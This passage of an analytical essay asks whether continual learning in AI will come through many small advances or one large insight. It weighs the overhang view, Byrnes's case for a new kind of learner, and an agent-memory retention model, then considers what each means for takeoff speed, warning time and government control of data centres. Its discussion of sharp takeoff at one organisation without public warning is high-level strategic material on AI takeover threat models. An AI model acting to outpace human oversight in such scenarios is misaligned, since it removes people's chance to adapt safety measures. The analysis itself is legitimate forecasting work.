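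Automation may also speed up some kinds of research more than others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes Import AI, sees little evidence that AI can produce paradigm-shifting insights. If continual learning needs only many small improvements, automated research could deliver them quickly, but it is much less certain to speed up the discovery of a new principle if one is needed.

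### The overhang view

In this debate, an overhang is a set of existing parts that could produce a sudden gain once combined. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that models already have two superhuman memories. Their weights hold more facts than a person could learn in several lifetimes, and a context window can hold a 300-page book word for word. Models lack only a way to move information from the context window into the weights. If methods such as Titans and Hope can do this in large models, and no other major obstacle appears, general AI may be closer than most people assume.

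The essay compares this with the arrival of reasoning models. METR estimates the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled about every seven months over six years, and every four to five months from 2024. Many people attribute the faster growth to reinforcement learning. Lasting memory might bring a similar acceleration, since agents on long tasks now lose information each time the software condenses their history.

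Some results fit this view well. SDFT can write new facts into a model's weights, and companies already use fast-changing memories in very large models. But nobody has shown the two working together, and most combinations remain untested. The argument also depends heavily on the essay's condition that no other obstacle appears. Choosing what to learn from a messy working day is one such obstacle, and neither Titans nor Hope was designed to overcome it.

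### Byrnes and a different kind of learner

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects human-like learning to come from a different kind of AI. He believes there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models lack and that companies imitate with enormous amounts of computation, data and labour. His evidence is the human cortex, which consists of roughly uniform repeating units that learn almost everything after birth, and whose design has to fit in a small genome. Humans invented farming, science and computers without any change to that design.

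He argues that even such a valuable algorithm could still be undiscovered, because useful ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, sometimes go unnoticed for decades. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. The proof of November 2026 doesn't weaken this argument, since the answer could have been found earlier. It poses more of a problem for his view that language models struggle in unfamiliar territory, although a proof can break new ground with existing concepts.

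Byrnes also doubts that a language model could improve indefinitely by training on its own experience. In the discussion of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he argues that it would sometimes reach wrong conclusions, train on them, become confident in them and so make more mistakes. Another participant answered that experiments and human reviewers could filter out the errors before the model trained on them. Self-distillation has improved models over a few stages of training with good demonstrations or feedback, but no published test has run long enough to show whether errors build up over years.

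He no longer predicts that language models will "plateau", because they could keep improving without becoming general, as chess engines have at chess. His position is therefore compatible with the gains of 2026, but also hard to test. His estimates of what the new kind of AI would need are guesses based on neuroscience. He thinks one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system, and that 0 to 30 person-years of work would take the new kind of AI from seeming irrelevant to being far more capable than people. *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same progress.

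He considers the history of the Transformer weak evidence for part of this. If researchers improved the core method less than tenfold after 2018, then a field gets close to the best version of a new idea fairly soon. A person who shares his view should give continual-learning papers almost no weight, because they improve the kind of system he expects to be replaced.

### Small steps in research and in capability

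The size of a research advance need not match the size of the resulting change in what AI can do. The views above cover all four combinations of small or large advances with gradual or sudden gains in ability.

| | Ability grows in small steps | Ability jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Many small research steps | Patel: each release learns slightly better on the job | Overhang: existing parts succeed once a company combines them |
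| One large insight | The Transformer: its advantage grew as companies trained larger models | Byrnes: a new kind of learner soon surpasses people |

The Transformer belongs in the lower left because its benefit increased with scale. If an idea's advantage grows tenfold over seven years as training runs get larger, the best models appear to become 39% more efficient each year, even without any new ideas.

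In continual learning, the size of a research advance can also differ from the size of the resulting gain in ability. Suppose an agent learns ten useful lessons a week and loses a fixed share of its stored lessons each week. The number it holds eventually levels off at ten divided by that share, which is 20 lessons if it loses half, 500 if it loses 2%, and 1,000 if it loses 1%. The improvement from 2% to 1% would look minor in a paper, yet it doubles the number of lessons the agent eventually holds. After six months the two agents would hold about 204 and 230 lessons, so even a test of that length would miss most of the difference.

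These distinctions matter for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If ability grows in small steps, companies and governments can watch agents improve at real jobs, see what goes wrong, and adapt their safety tests before the stakes are highest. Rivals probably stay close in ability. But small steps can come quickly. Patel himself imagines agents that work in many jobs at once and send what they learn to a central model, which combines it and passes it on to every copy.

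Kokotajlo's scenario would provide several years of gradual warning and then very little time. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that the need for millions of examples of every job would slow such an acceleration but not stop it. An overhang could cause a jump at a single company, though published parts would help others follow.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that if the best ideas help only at large scale, the largest companies gain most from them, and limits on computation would slow both the discovery and the use of such ideas. Governments could then influence the pace by controlling large data centres. Such controls would hardly help if Byrnes is right, because tens of thousands of groups could afford to train the new kind of system. He expects a sharp takeoff in one place, with no warning from an earlier, weaker version in public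 use.
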